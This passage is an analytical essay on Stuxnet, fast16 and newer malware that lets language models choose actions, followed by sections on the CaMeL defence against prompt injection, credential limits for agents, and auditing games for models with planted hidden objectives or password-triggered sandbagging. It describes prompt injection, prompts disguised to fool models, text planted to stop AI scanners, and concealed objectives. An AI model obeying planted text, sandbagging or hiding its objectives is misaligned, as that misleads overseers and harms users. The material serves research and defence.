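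That removed two of the three candidates from April. SentinelLABS had noticed the stray matches early in its work, but thought the model's reasons for dismissing them were better than its own. The result is not fully independent, because the researchers decided what evidence to give the model and when, and challenged its work at important points.

The stray matches also matter to any claim about what fast16 would never do. The density check controls when the payload falsifies results, but the driver changes a program's instructions before any simulation starts. On an infected machine, the loose rules might have damaged software that the attackers had no interest in, and an analyst who read only the density check would have missed this possibility.

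### Limits on spread

Before fast16 installs itself, it looks in the Windows registry for 18 security products, mostly personal firewalls, and stops if it finds any of them. SentinelLABS thought the list showed which products the operators expected to find on their targets' networks. An operator could override the check and force the program to spread.

To find other machines, the carrier lists the servers and shared folders visible on the network and looks up their addresses. According to Symantec, it checks each address against a same-subnet rule and three ranges, 10.x.x.x, 172.16.x.x and 192.168.x.x. A subnet is a block of neighbouring addresses. Organisations use the three ranges inside their own networks, and the public internet does not route traffic to them. If a machine qualifies, fast16 uses the logged-in user's credentials to copy itself to it and starts the copy as a Windows service.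 It then sleeps for a set time and repeats the search.

Symantec concluded that the attackers had designed fast16 to stay inside the target network. Its rules are better evidence of such a design than anything in Stuxnet was, but they don't identify a particular network, because offices everywhere use the same private addresses. If somebody carried an infected laptop to another organisation, the machines around it could also satisfy the rules.

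fast16 probably spread to other computers to keep engineers from catching its errors. An engineer who distrusted a result might repeat the calculation on another computer, and if fast16 had already infected that one too, she would get the same wrong answer. Guerrero-Saade told Fountain that the idea was to drive these people nuts.

Neither published analysis reports an end date. The carrier repeats its search until it has failed too often or something outside stops it. The driver does not run on Windows 7 or later, so the payload would have stopped working as its targets bought new computers, whatever the attackers intended. These findings come from a single sample. The address ranges are part of a configuration that the carrier prepares when it runs, and another setting controls whether it installs the driver, so other copies could have spread more widely or carried no active payload.

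### What is still in dispute

Symantec found three versions of the sabotage code and calls them mechanisms A, B and C. B targets LS-DYNA and C targets AUTODYN. Nobody has identified the software that A was written for. Mechanism A cuts a result to 10% of its true value when an input lies between 30 and 65, which suggests that it targets the same kind of simulation as the other two, but many programs could be the target.

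There is also less evidence for the identification of AUTODYN than for that of LS-DYNA. Symantec says it can confirm both, and notes that mechanism C searches memory for a piece of text that occurs in AUTODYN. In June, Santamarta was still asking readers for a copy of AUTODYN from around 2005. SentinelLABS also lacked the right version when it set the benchmark stage that treated the AUTODYN link as a claim to test.

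There is more disagreement about what the users saw. In Zero Day's account, based on interviews with Symantec's researchers and Albright, fast16 showed engineers a pressure that was too low, so they believed a working design had failed. They would then have wasted months fixing a problem that did not exist. Reversemode argues nearly the opposite. In its analysis, the false values go back into the calculation, so the simulated metal resists too little and compresses too much, which would make a design look better than it was. Symantec's own test of the LS-DYNA code also produced too much compression.

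Both could be true of the same run, since an engineer would see a pressure that was too low and a density that was too high. Symantec left open whether users saw a false failure, a false success or plain anomalies.

It is also unclear whether an expert would have noticed. Albright thought that a reduction of 1 to 5% would not have looked unusual. In the LS-DYNA version, the values fall in a straight line from 100% at a density of 30 to 1% at a density of 60. At 33, the density in Symantec's test, the reduction is:

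```
99% × (33 - 30) / (60 - 30) = 9.9%
```

That is about twice the upper end of Albright's range. Symantec has some indirect evidence that users noticed something. In the file, a group of rules for an older version of the software comes after one for a newer version. If the attackers wrote the groups in that order, users may have gone back to the older version because the results looked wrong, and the attackers may then have added rules for it.

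Santamarta has proposed a more direct piece of evidence, a video of an Iranian simulation that Israel's prime minister showed in 2018. Santamarta estimated a final density of about 47 from the size of the core at the start and end of the video. That seemed implausibly high, and it matched one of the end values stored in fast16. The match is less convincing because the video came from LS-DYNA, while Symantec lists the 47 under the code for AUTODYN. Density also depends on the cube of the radius, so a 5% error in the measured ratio of the radii would put the result anywhere from about 40 to 54. Santamarta thought the idea deserved serious consideration but did not claim to be qualified to settle it, and asked for somebody with the right background to look at the video.

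## What the limits said about the designers' intentions

Analysts who agree on what fast16's instructions do still disagree about whether its makers wanted engineers to see a false failure or a false success. People have argued in a similar way about the aims of Stuxnet's makers, based on its narrow target test, its end dates and its wide spread. For Stuxnet, there is also evidence from outside the code, including officials' accounts and later reporting on how the program reached Natanz.

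### Lawyers or secrecy

Richard Clarke, who had served three US presidents as counterterrorism chief, thought the limits came from lawyers. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Richard Clarke on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack*, an interview from early 2012, he said Stuxnet felt as if "a team of Washington lawyers" had written or governed it. He had sat through many meetings where government lawyers reviewed proposals for covert action and wanted to confine the effects to the target. He saw their influence in Stuxnet's target test and its end date.

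Clarke was a consultant by then, and he presented this as his own inference. He also got some details wrong. He reduced the target test to four questions: whether the network runs industrial control software, whether the software comes from Siemens, whether it is Step 7, and whether it is in contact with a motor from one of two companies. He said only Natanz could pass, but a factory with a single Vacon converter might also pass his version. The real test is much stricter. He also said the end date had failed, perhaps because computers with pirated software had wrong clocks, but that date, 24 June 2012, had not yet arrived when he spoke.

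His main argument holds despite these mistakes. Lawyers do ask for limits, and Stuxnet has them. But spies want the same limits to avoid detection, as Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin pointed out in a 2017 paper on limiting the effects of cyber weapons. Breaking a few centrifuges once would not have delayed Iran much, so the attackers had to use Stuxnet repeatedly and keep it hidden in the meantime. Damage at an unrelated factory might have led somebody to investigate.

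Bellovin and colleagues also say that the designer of a discriminating attack must be able to direct the weapon at chosen targets, and that the weapon must do little harm to anything else. To meet the first condition, the designer needs a description that fits only the target, ideally down to the serial numbers of its components, and the weapon must check its surroundings against it. The second condition is harder to meet, because computers depend on each other in ways that an attacker may not know about. A foreign ministry's mail server might also serve the health ministry. Damaging a machine can do more harm than destroying it, because the systems connected to it may cope with a lost connection but not with false data.

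A narrow target test is therefore good evidence of what the designers knew, but weaker evidence of why they used that knowledge, because an attack may need it to work. Stuxnet 0.5 reads the labels on the valves partly to identify which devices to close. At a plant with different labels, it would have had no devices to send its commands to, whatever its makers thought about harming bystanders.

Spying programs provide a rough comparison. Aitel (2016), in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, complained that a draft of that paper put spying tools and attack tools in the same category. The distinction matters here because a program that only copies files raises fewer legal concerns about physical damage. Yet Duqu had a deactivation timer, and Gauss's code on USB sticks deleted itself after 30 runs. Secrecy seems enough to explain these limits.

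To tell the two explanations apart, an outsider would need a limit that serves one purpose at the expense of the other. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Yet another reason to keep the lawyers out of cyberops* took Clarke's remark to mean that such conflicts are common, because operations are far from covert once lawyers have finished with them. Bellovin and colleagues discuss having attackers tell software makers about the flaws they used as soon as an operation ends, to protect other potential victims. Such a disclosure would be hard to explain as secrecy. By contrast, Flame overwrote the files it deleted, which hid evidence without sparing anyone harm. The best evidence would be a record of a legal review in which lawyers demanded a change that the operators did not want, but nobody has published one for Stuxnet.

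Stuxnet also lacks a technical means of disabling the code on an infected controller, a limit that a cautious lawyer might have been expected to want. Langner points out that the attackers would instead have had to telephone Natanz and tell the engineers to reload their controllers from a clean computer. Lawyers may still have reviewed the program, but if they did, they either missed the problem or accepted it.

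### Breaking centrifuges slowly

Langner called Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon". He thought its makers wanted to shorten the working life of Iran's centrifuges and leave the engineers baffled by their own control systems. The first payload, which raises the gas pressure by closing valves, is his main example, but he draws on both:

- The first payload monitors the plant closely during an attack and then breaks off. Attackers who wanted a catastrophe could have let the pressure go on rising.
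- If the gas had turned solid, it would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per controller at once, and Iranian engineers could have found the cause fairly easily.
- Iran had plenty of spares. In the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb.
- The second payload, which changes the motor speeds, leaves the plant's protection system working, although the attackers already had code that could interfere with it.

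The first point depends on when the payload stops. Langner thought that it probably relied on vibration sensors, but McDonald and colleagues found that it stops when the pressure reaches five times the expected value, or after about two hours. The gas might already be turning solid at that pressure, according to estimates by the Institute for Science and International Security. Langner thought the gas turns solid at a lower pressure than the institute estimated, 100 millibars (about 75 torr), which makes this more likely. The comparison is rough because the payload measures pressure in the pipes, not at the rotor wall. Still, a cutoff this high is poor evidence that the designers took great care to avoid a catastrophe.

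Langner's figures for Iran's stock of spares cover 2008 to 2010, but the first payload was complete by November 2007. A large stock in 2010 helps to explain why the attackers might have been content with slow damage by then, but it is weaker evidence of what they wanted when they designed the payload.

The second payload's short attacks fit Langner's view better. The 15-minute attack seems to end before the motors reach full speed, and the institute thought the motors might slow by less than 200 Hz during the 50-minute attack. A designer who wanted to be sure of wrecking every rotor could have set longer attacks. But longer attacks would have been easier to notice, so the short ones also fit a designer who wanted to destroy as many centrifuges as possible without being caught.

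Officials' accounts support part of Langner's argument. David Sanger's New York Times article of June 2012, which D'Ascanio reprints in shortened form, quotes one of the architects of the early attack, who expected the Iranians to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". Sanger also reports that no two attacks were exactly alike, which would have made a common cause harder to find. However, he describes tests in which centrifuges from Libya's abandoned nuclear program tore themselves apart, and he treats those tests as a success. The planners evidently wanted to confuse the engineers, but they do not seem to have objected to sudden destruction.

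Maintenance records from Natanz could help to settle the matter. If rotors mostly failed in the weeks between attacks, the attacks were wearing them out, but if they failed in groups during the attacks, Stuxnet was destroying them directly. Iran has not published such records. President Ahmadinejad said only that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

### Accepting the risk of discovery

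Langner also argued that the attackers became less worried about discovery between the two versions. The early version looked much like an ordinary Step 7 project, and the only odd thing was a missing copyright notice. Langner points out in *Stuxnet und die Folgen* (2017) that it used no zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. The later version used several, along with stolen certificates that made its drivers look legitimate. He thought these unusual features were bound to attract any antivirus researcher who came across them.

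The later attack on the controllers was also cruder. It suspended the plant's own program for up to 50 minutes, which an experienced engineer could have discovered with ordinary diagnostic tools. Staff in the centrifuge hall might have heard the motors change speed if they had taken off their ear protection. If Natanz used Siemens's monitoring software, which Langner could not confirm, the infected computers would also have queried the controllers every five seconds for data that Stuxnet had placed on them. In the laboratory, his team noticed this traffic within hours.

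This shows that the attackers took more risks, but they may have had little choice. Langner himself suggested that they could no longer infect the computers of authorised staff directly, or that outside companies they had no access to were installing the system that drove the motors. Either problem would have forced them to build a program that could spread by itself. The attackers also used stolen certificates to keep Windows from rejecting the drivers, which suggests they were not indifferent to the risks.

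He gave several possible reasons for the switch from valves to motors. The first attack might have destroyed more than its makers intended, or achieved nothing, or somebody might just have wanted to try something new. He also speculated that new people had taken over the operation and saw some benefit in discovery, because it would show the world what American cyber weapons could do. As evidence, he cited officials' willingness to talk to Sanger. But officials who were willing to talk in 2012 could still have badly wanted to keep the operation secret in 2009. In Sanger's account, Obama and his advisers reacted to the discovery by asking whether the rest of the operation was in jeopardy.

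### Did Stuxnet escape from Natanz?

Sanger's sources blamed the discovery on an accident. They said Stuxnet should never have left the machines at Natanz, but an error in a new variant let it spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges. When he later connected the computer to the internet elsewhere, the program did not detect that its surroundings had changed and began copying itself around the world. One official told Obama that the Israelis had probably modified the code, and that it was unclear whether the Americans had been involved.

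Langner replied that this made little sense and sounded like an attempt to shift the blame. His later paper explains why a laptop could not have caught Stuxnet from a controller. An infected controller holds only the payload and none of the code that infects Windows computers. The engineer's laptop could still have caught Stuxnet from an infected Windows computer in the plant.

The infection records are a bigger problem for Sanger's sources. All the infections that Symantec traced began at five organisations, and the first dates from June 2009, a year before the supposed escape. Kaspersky identified the first infected computer as a machine named KASPERSKY in the network domain ISIE. It was infected only hours after the attackers compiled the program. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet Patient Zero* (2014) argues that this was too little time to put the file on a USB stick and deliver it, so the attackers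 probably used another technique. The argument depends on the clocks of two computers being right, but it suggests that the attackers had a way into that organisation and chose to start there.

Ars Technica's *Stuxnet worm infected high-profile targets before hitting Iran nukes* quotes Kim Zetter, the journalist who wrote *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), on an offensive against four companies that made or installed industrial control systems. One of them, Foolad Technic, made automated systems mostly for steel and power companies. Zetter thought the attackers had probably picked the four because they were Natanz contractors whose infected employees would carry the program inside.

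If she is right, Stuxnet was outside Natanz from the start because its makers had put it there. The records do not rule out that some copies entered the plant and came out again, but the program did not need to escape to spread. Langner describes how a contractor with other customers could infect a cement plant, where other contractors would pick up the program and take it further. Some of these companies had private network connections between countries, which Stuxnet would have treated as local.

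Sanger's dates also fit badly with other evidence. His sources said that a version released after the discovery disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010. But according to Albright and colleagues, Iran had already removed about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010. Either Natanz had two losses of about the same size, or one of these accounts has the order of events wrong. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in November 2010 that the virus had arrived "one year and several months ago", which is consistent with the release in June 2009.

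Sanger's sources may still have been right that nobody wanted Stuxnet to spread so widely. In his reply to Sanger, Langner called the spread a side effect that the makers had not anticipated, but by November 2013 he thought they had clearly anticipated and accepted it. He pointed out that Stuxnet sent its operators the names and addresses of infected computers, so a wide spread might have led them to other contractors or even to secret nuclear sites. But operators would also want such reports from a program they expected to stay within a few companies, so the code is consistent with both of his views.

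Reason's *Claim That Stuxnet "Escaped" Called Spin To Disguise Wider Deployment* reports an expert's view that the spread was deliberate and that officials invented the accident to hide a broader operation. The infection records support deliberate releases at a handful of Iranian organisations, but not a plan to infect computers in more than 150 countries.

The worldwide spread may not have led to the discovery. Schneier on Security's *Another Stuxnet Post* (2012) includes the objection that VirusBlokAda found the program on computers it supported in Iran. The program could have reached those computers without ever spreading outside the country.

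### The reported Dutch role

Later reporting gave a different account of how the early version reached Natanz. In 2019, Zetter and the Dutch journalist Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that the Dutch intelligence agency AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad (Security Affairs, *The role of a secret Dutch mole in the US-Israeli Stuxnet attack*). They relied on four intelligence sources, according to The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program*, which dates the delivery to 2007. The engineer first supplied data that helped the programmers target the plant, according to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*. He later got in by posing as a mechanic, and either loaded the program from a USB stick or infected another engineer's system.

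This fits the code well. Stuxnet 0.5 could spread only through infected Step 7 projects, so somebody had to bring it to an engineer's computer. It also fits Langner's suggestion, made six years earlier, that the attackers had started with direct access to the plant and later lost it. The reports support the claim that they started with direct access, but that they lost it is still only inferred from the later version's greater ability to spread.

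In January 2024, Modderkolk published a different account in the newspaper de Volkskrant. SecurityWeek reports that he now identified the agent as Van Sabben, a Dutchman who did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. One source said Van Sabben had installed a water pump carrying the malware, which could spread once somebody connected the pump to the network. This is harder to reconcile with the code. If the pump contained only an infected controller, it could not have infected a computer, which is also Langner's objection to the escape story. The pump would have needed to come with an infected Windows machine or project file. It is also unclear whether Van Sabben knew what he was carrying.

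The 2024 account also bears on Clarke's argument about lawyers. Leiden University (2024) quotes the legal scholar Wim Voermans, who objected that the parliamentary committee overseeing the Dutch services had heard nothing about the mission. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* disputes that the services acted independently. If Voermans is right, a program with an exceptionally narrow target test reached Natanz with the help of a country whose oversight had failed. The Dutch did not design the test, so this reveals little about American lawyers, but it shows why an outsider should not treat careful code as evidence of careful legal control over the whole operation.

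### What a limit can rule out

A limit is good evidence that the designers did not have an aim it would have prevented them from achieving. An outsider can rule out two aims for Stuxnet this way, without interviewing anyone. Its checks on the controller would have prevented a general attack on Siemens customers, and the two-hour cutoff in version 0.5 would have prevented it from keeping the valves shut until every centrifuge failed.

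The code is much less useful for distinguishing between aims that call for the same limit. Sparing other factories, staying hidden and finding the right valves all required a narrow test, and the designers may have wanted all three. They may also have disagreed with each other. A lawyer could have asked for an end date to reduce harm, and an operator could have welcomed it because old copies might expose the operation. Two governments worked on Stuxnet, and if Sanger's sources are right, some of the American officials who briefed the president did not know who had made the latest changes.

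## Programs that leave decisions to a language model

Key numbers in Stuxnet and fast16 meant little to analysts until outside specialists recognised them. Some newer malware is easier to interpret because part of it is in plain English. When it runs, it sends a written request, called a prompt, to a language model and carries out the reply. An analyst can read the prompt in a captured file but not the reply, which doesn't exist until the program runs and can differ from one run to the next.

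### What analysts recovered

CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported the first such program known from real attacks. On 10 July 2025 it identified emails to government bodies with an attachment that posed as a ministry document. The attachment contained LAMEHUG, which collects documents and details about the computer and sends them to the attackers' servers. LAMEHUG uses Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to reach Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, the model returns one-line Windows commands, which LAMEHUG runs. The model generates these commands from text descriptions, according to CERT-UA's alert, quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*. CERT-UA linked the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a group associated with Russian military intelligence.

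Analysts therefore knew the task but not the exact commands. For LAMEHUG this left little uncertainty, because there are a limited number of ways to list a computer's hardware in one line. Its task descriptions were part of the file, so the model could word a command differently on each machine, but the attackers would have had to supply new descriptions to give it a different job. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* quotes an IBM advisory as saying that the design lets attackers adapt their tactics during a compromise without new payloads, which seems too strong a claim for this program.

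PromptLock left more to the model. ESET (2025) found samples of it on VirusTotal and identified the model as gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. The samples contained fixed prompts, which the model turned into scripts that listed a victim's files, inspected them, copied some out and encrypted them. ESET could describe these steps but could not list the scripts' instructions in advance, because the model wrote new scripts each time. ESET thought a function for destroying data did not exist yet.

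ESET had seen no attacks using PromptLock and considered it a proof of concept or unfinished work. On 3 September 2025 it added that academic researchers had contacted it about a very similar prototype. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the researchers were at New York University and had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal themselves. The researchers wrote prompts requesting working ransomware because they wanted to publish a paper about it.

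SentinelLABS looked for more samples by searching for prompts and access keys, which programs of this kind usually carry. An access key identifies a customer to the model's provider. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a search of a year of VirusTotal samples that found more than 7,000 samples with over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs that leaked a key, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so a key alone is poor evidence of malware.

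The search for prompts used a language model to judge whether their purpose was malicious. The search led to MalTerminal, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone deployed it. The program contacts an address that OpenAI deprecated in November 2023, so its author probably wrote it before then.

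In September 2026, Cisco's research group Talos announced CLOSEDQUORUM, a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. Fetterman's *The Closed Quorum* (2026) calls it the first publicly documented Windows malware to let commercial language models choose its next action after deployment. It can query up to four models: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini. Each votes for an action from a fixed menu. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) lists the options as stealing data, injecting code or keeping the malware on the machine. The malware takes the action with the most votes, and DeepSeek's vote settles a tie. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* quotes the prompt, which addresses each model as an "advanced malware strategist".

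Fetterman confirmed the voting procedure by reading the code. The public copy has placeholders instead of access keys, so Talos never watched the program run from start to finish. Talos also could not confirm that anyone had used it in an attack. Talos thinks the developer meant to sell the program as a service and add each customer's keys when compiling a copy.

Even without a complete run, analysts could say more about CLOSEDQUORUM's limits than about PromptLock's. Each item on the menu starts a fixed routine in the file, so an analyst can list everything a vote can set off, though she can't predict the order. Three actions and ten decisions allow 3^10, or 59,049, different sequences, but all of them use only those three routines. An analyst can't make such a list for PromptLock, because its model writes the instructions it runs.

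### What a prompt is evidence of

If a program sends a prompt to a model, the prompt is good evidence of what the author asked the model to do. But a file can also contain text that only looks like a prompt. Help Net Security reports that some attackers embed text meant to stop an AI-based scanner from analysing their malware. Talos traced one such text to a security instructor and then found it in unrelated malware. An analyst could mistake such text for the program's instructions to a model. CAIRN, the search tool Talos used, therefore separates samples that merely contain AI-related text from those with a combination of traces suggesting that the program uses a model.

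Malware authors can also hide a prompt's purpose from the model. In *Ransomware 3.0*, the paper behind PromptLock, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) worded each request to look legitimate and never showed the model the whole plan. One prompt is a request for code that prints the contents of some files so that somebody can check them for personal information. An analyst who had only that prompt could mistake it for part of a privacy audit, and would need the rest of the program to see where the results go.

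Prompts are weaker evidence of what a program will do, as the same experiments show. The New York University team tried its prompts with two open models from OpenAI, one with 20 billion weights and the other with 120 billion. They ran each model ten times on each of three kinds of machine. One step was to extract the contents of sensitive files, and the models completed it this often:

| Machine | 20-billion model | 120-billion model |
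|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 90% | 20% |
| Company server | 100% | 10% |
| Industrial controller | 90% | 40% |

The larger model was better at most of the other tasks but often refused this one, citing its policy on private data. Ten runs per machine is few, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. With the same prompts, switching models turned a step that nearly always worked into one that usually failed.

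A refusal did not necessarily stop the attack. In one run that the team examined closely, the larger model refused to extract the files' contents. The program still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files, using a list from an earlier step, and lacked only the details for a personalised ransom note. So an outsider who knows that a model will refuse a request still has to read the code to learn what the program does next.

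Results also varied between runs of the same model. Models normally choose each word partly at random, and the team left this randomness on. On the company server, the smaller model chose to encrypt files in all ten runs, and in one run it also chose to steal them. The prompts specified a cipher, but the smaller model followed the specification in only one of eight runs where its encryption worked. Most of the other versions had small errors that an attacker could allow for when unlocking the files, but the team warned that in rare cases such errors could make the files impossible to recover, an outcome that was not in any prompt.

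The prototype had something like a target test, because its instructions were to select sensitive files and leave the system's own files alone. In each run, the team planted ten sensitive files among several hundred in all, and on average the smaller model found 63% of the planted files and the larger 69%. These figures do not show how many harmless files the models also selected, which an outsider would need to know before saying that the instruction confined the program.

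ESET's samples lacked a function for destroying data, but the prototype in the paper has one, and it worked in nearly all the tests. The samples may have come from an earlier stage. Adding the function takes little more than another prompt, so its absence from one sample is very weak evidence that the next will lack it too.

An analyst can download gpt-oss-20b, or the Qwen model that LAMEHUG uses, and test the same weights, but she can't download Gemini, which Google runs on its own servers. If Google replaces Gemini with a newer version, CLOSEDQUORUM's votes may change even though nobody has altered its file.

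A provider can also cancel an access key, which Security Affairs describes as a weakness of this kind of malware. SC Media lists refusals, usage limits and closed accounts among the things that could slow or halt CLOSEDQUORUM. Flame's infections ended when its operators gave the command, but here a company with no part in the attack could cut the program off from the model that makes its decisions. Outsiders can't rely on this to end the attack by a given date, because they don't know when the provider will notice, and an attacker with another key could build another copy. PromptLock doesn't have this weakness, because its model can run on a computer that the attacker controls.

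### CaMeL: a plan that later text cannot change

CLOSEDQUORUM's menu is ordinary code that restricts what a model's reply can set off. Developers of legitimate agents use the same kind of restriction to protect them against attacks such as indirect prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in an email or web page to redirect an agent that reads it. For example, a line in an invoice might ask the agent to forward the user's files. Defences that rely on wording or extra training can make a model less likely to obey planted text, but *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that they offer no formal guarantee.

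CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits what happens when planted text does fool a model. It combines two models with an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out code line by line. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the latest pump report to the maintenance lead named in a contacts file:

1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but not the files, writes a short program:

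```
contacts = read("contacts.txt")
address  = extract("maintenance lead's email", contacts)
report   = read("pump_report.pdf")
send(report, address)
```

2. The interpreter runs the first line and records that the contents came from the contacts file.
3. For the second line, the interpreter passes the contacts to a second model, the quarantined one, which has no tools and can only return an answer. The interpreter keeps track of where that answer came from.
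4. Before it sends the report, the interpreter checks the action against a security policy, for example that pump reports may go only to company addresses. If the policy forbids the action, the interpreter blocks it.

Suppose a line in the contacts file tells any AI system to delete all reports. The line may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot delete anything. The planning model had already written the program, which contains no deletion step. An auditor can establish this by reading the interpreter's code, without trying any attacks, and the conclusion does not depend on how either model behaves when it reads the file. For a learned agent, this is unusually close to what an analyst can say after tracing every instruction that opens a valve.

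The protection is weaker for the values that the program handles. The planted line might instead cause the quarantined model to return an outsider's address. The plan would stay the same, but the interpreter would send the report to that address unless the policy forbade it. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not stop a user from requesting something harmful that the policy allows.

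AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents simulated office tasks and plants attacks in the material they read. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as substantially more secure than three simpler defences: removing unneeded tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. It calls the accompanying loss of usefulness "comparatively modest".

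CaMeL rules out some tasks, because the agent's plan cannot depend on the contents of untrusted text. If a user tells the agent to do whatever a plumber's email asks, the agent would have to take its steps from the email, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. A strict policy can also block a harmless action. The company then has to relax the policy or do without the task, and each exception gives an auditor more to check.

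*Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies the CaMeL design to systems with several cooperating agents. In these systems, planted text that one agent reads can reach another in the first agent's results. In one example, an agent that queries a database and an agent that coordinates the work both receive the planted text as the output of a tool. CaMeL treats the text as data in both places, so the text changes neither agent's plan. The paper predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems likely for complicated tasks, but better planning won't help when the right steps depend on the contents of an untrusted message.

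### One rule in three places

A company might run a maintenance agent on a computer called pump-07 under the rule "act only on this host, and stop after 24 June". The company could put the rule in the model's weights, prompt or permissions.

If the rule is trained into the model's weights, an auditor has no written condition to read and has to test the model. She can tell the model that it is on pump-08, or that the date is 25 June, and count how often it acts. But the model depends on the surrounding software for the date and the name of the computer, so if the software still reports 1 June in July, even a perfectly trained model will keep acting.

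With the rule in the prompt, she can read it, confirm that the software sends it with every request, and use a hash to check that nobody has changed the wording. She still has to test whether the model complies, and even a long run of clean tests leaves room for doubt. If the model broke the rule at random once in every 1,000 attempts, she could run 1,000 tests and still have a good chance of seeing no violation:

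```
0.999^1000 = 0.37, or 37%
```

Her tests might also leave out a situation that the agent encounters in use, such as finding a planted note that the company has extended the deadline to December.

The company could instead give the agent a credential, a digital pass that the tools on pump-07 require before they act:

```
valid_on: pump-07
expires:  25 June, 00:00
```

The auditor can read the code that checks the credential and test it much as the earlier analyst tested her valve. She presents the credential on pump-07 and then on pump-08, and again a minute before and a minute after midnight. These tests don't involve the model, so the results would still hold if the company replaced it the next day. If a separate server checks the expiry time, setting back the clock on pump-07 doesn't extend the credential.

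The code may still contain mistakes. If it compares only the computer's name, somebody could rename another machine pump-07 and the credential would work there. If the company and the server are in different time zones, the agent may stop several hours early or late. The auditor can find such errors by reading and testing the code if she thinks to look for them.

Omissions are harder to find because the code that checks one credential contains no record of the others. The agent might find a second credential with no expiry date on the same computer. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes a laboratory test by the security company Darktrace in which a user's tools had left Claude credentials on a developer's machine.

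A credential may also give access to more than its owner realises. In Darktrace's test, a standard access key also opened a storage service on the same platform, while credentials issued through OAuth, a common system for granting limited access, did not. An auditor who checked only the key's expiry date would not have learned about the storage service. Tim Bazalgette of Darktrace regarded the key's wider access as a trade-off between capability and exposure, not a flaw. He advised using OAuth or a similar system where possible, and otherwise keeping keys short-lived and narrow in scope.

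The credential also limits only the actions that require it. On 23 June, the agent could use its valid credential to schedule a nightly job on pump-07. If the computer runs the job without checking the credential again, the job will continue into July, much as Stuxnet's code on a PLC could keep running after the installer's end date.

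## Auditors searching for a planted objective in a model

If a company relies on a model's training rather than a credential to keep an agent off pump-08, an auditor has to find out what that training put into the weights. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well outsiders can do this. One team plants a property in a model, and a second team looks for it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows what it planted, it can score the second team's answer.

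### A model trained to please its scorer

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The planted objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. For example, if a reward model gave extra points to answers that end with a proverb, a chat model trained on its scores might start adding proverbs to repair instructions. Marks and colleagues also trained their model to conceal that it was exploiting such biases.

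*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open copy of this model that other researchers later built. Those researchers trained the copy on AI-written documents and examples of the behaviour, then trained it not to disclose the objective. Shenoy and colleagues tested it for 52 separate behaviours, all serving the one objective.

Three of the four teams in the original game found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Their methods included searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour and looking inside the model. The team that failed was the one limited to queries, according to the comparison that Goyal and colleagues cite.

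Of these methods, searching the training data is most like finding a programmer's comments in malware. If somebody plants an objective by training the model on documents that describe it, an auditor who can search those documents may find the description. This would not work for an objective that arose by accident, because nobody would have written it down.

In one behavioural test, auditors have the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. Training a model to withhold information as the assistant may not change what it writes as the user, so these messages can contain information that its usual replies omit.

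To look inside the model, teams used a sparse autoencoder. As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which depend on both the text and the weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these lists down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams in the game found the objective by inspecting active features. A feature's label is less reliable than the Profibus register that identified Stuxnet's frequency converters, because the label is a summary of examples, often written by an AI model.

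The game involved only one objective and four teams, so one team's failure using queries alone is weak evidence that queries can't succeed. It also included no harmless models, so it couldn't test whether teams would report a planted objective where there was none.

### Models trained to hide ability

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game to which the UK AI Security Institute added harmless models. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one can. Developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags could be released to the public with too few safeguards.

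A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. Two of the models sandbagged unless the input contained a password, so the red team could prove they still had the ability. Cedar sandbagged on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking exercises. Oak's password was two-space indentation in the description of its tools, instead of the usual four spaces. An auditor would have had little reason to vary the indentation, just as the analyst of the pump program had little reason to vary the user's name.

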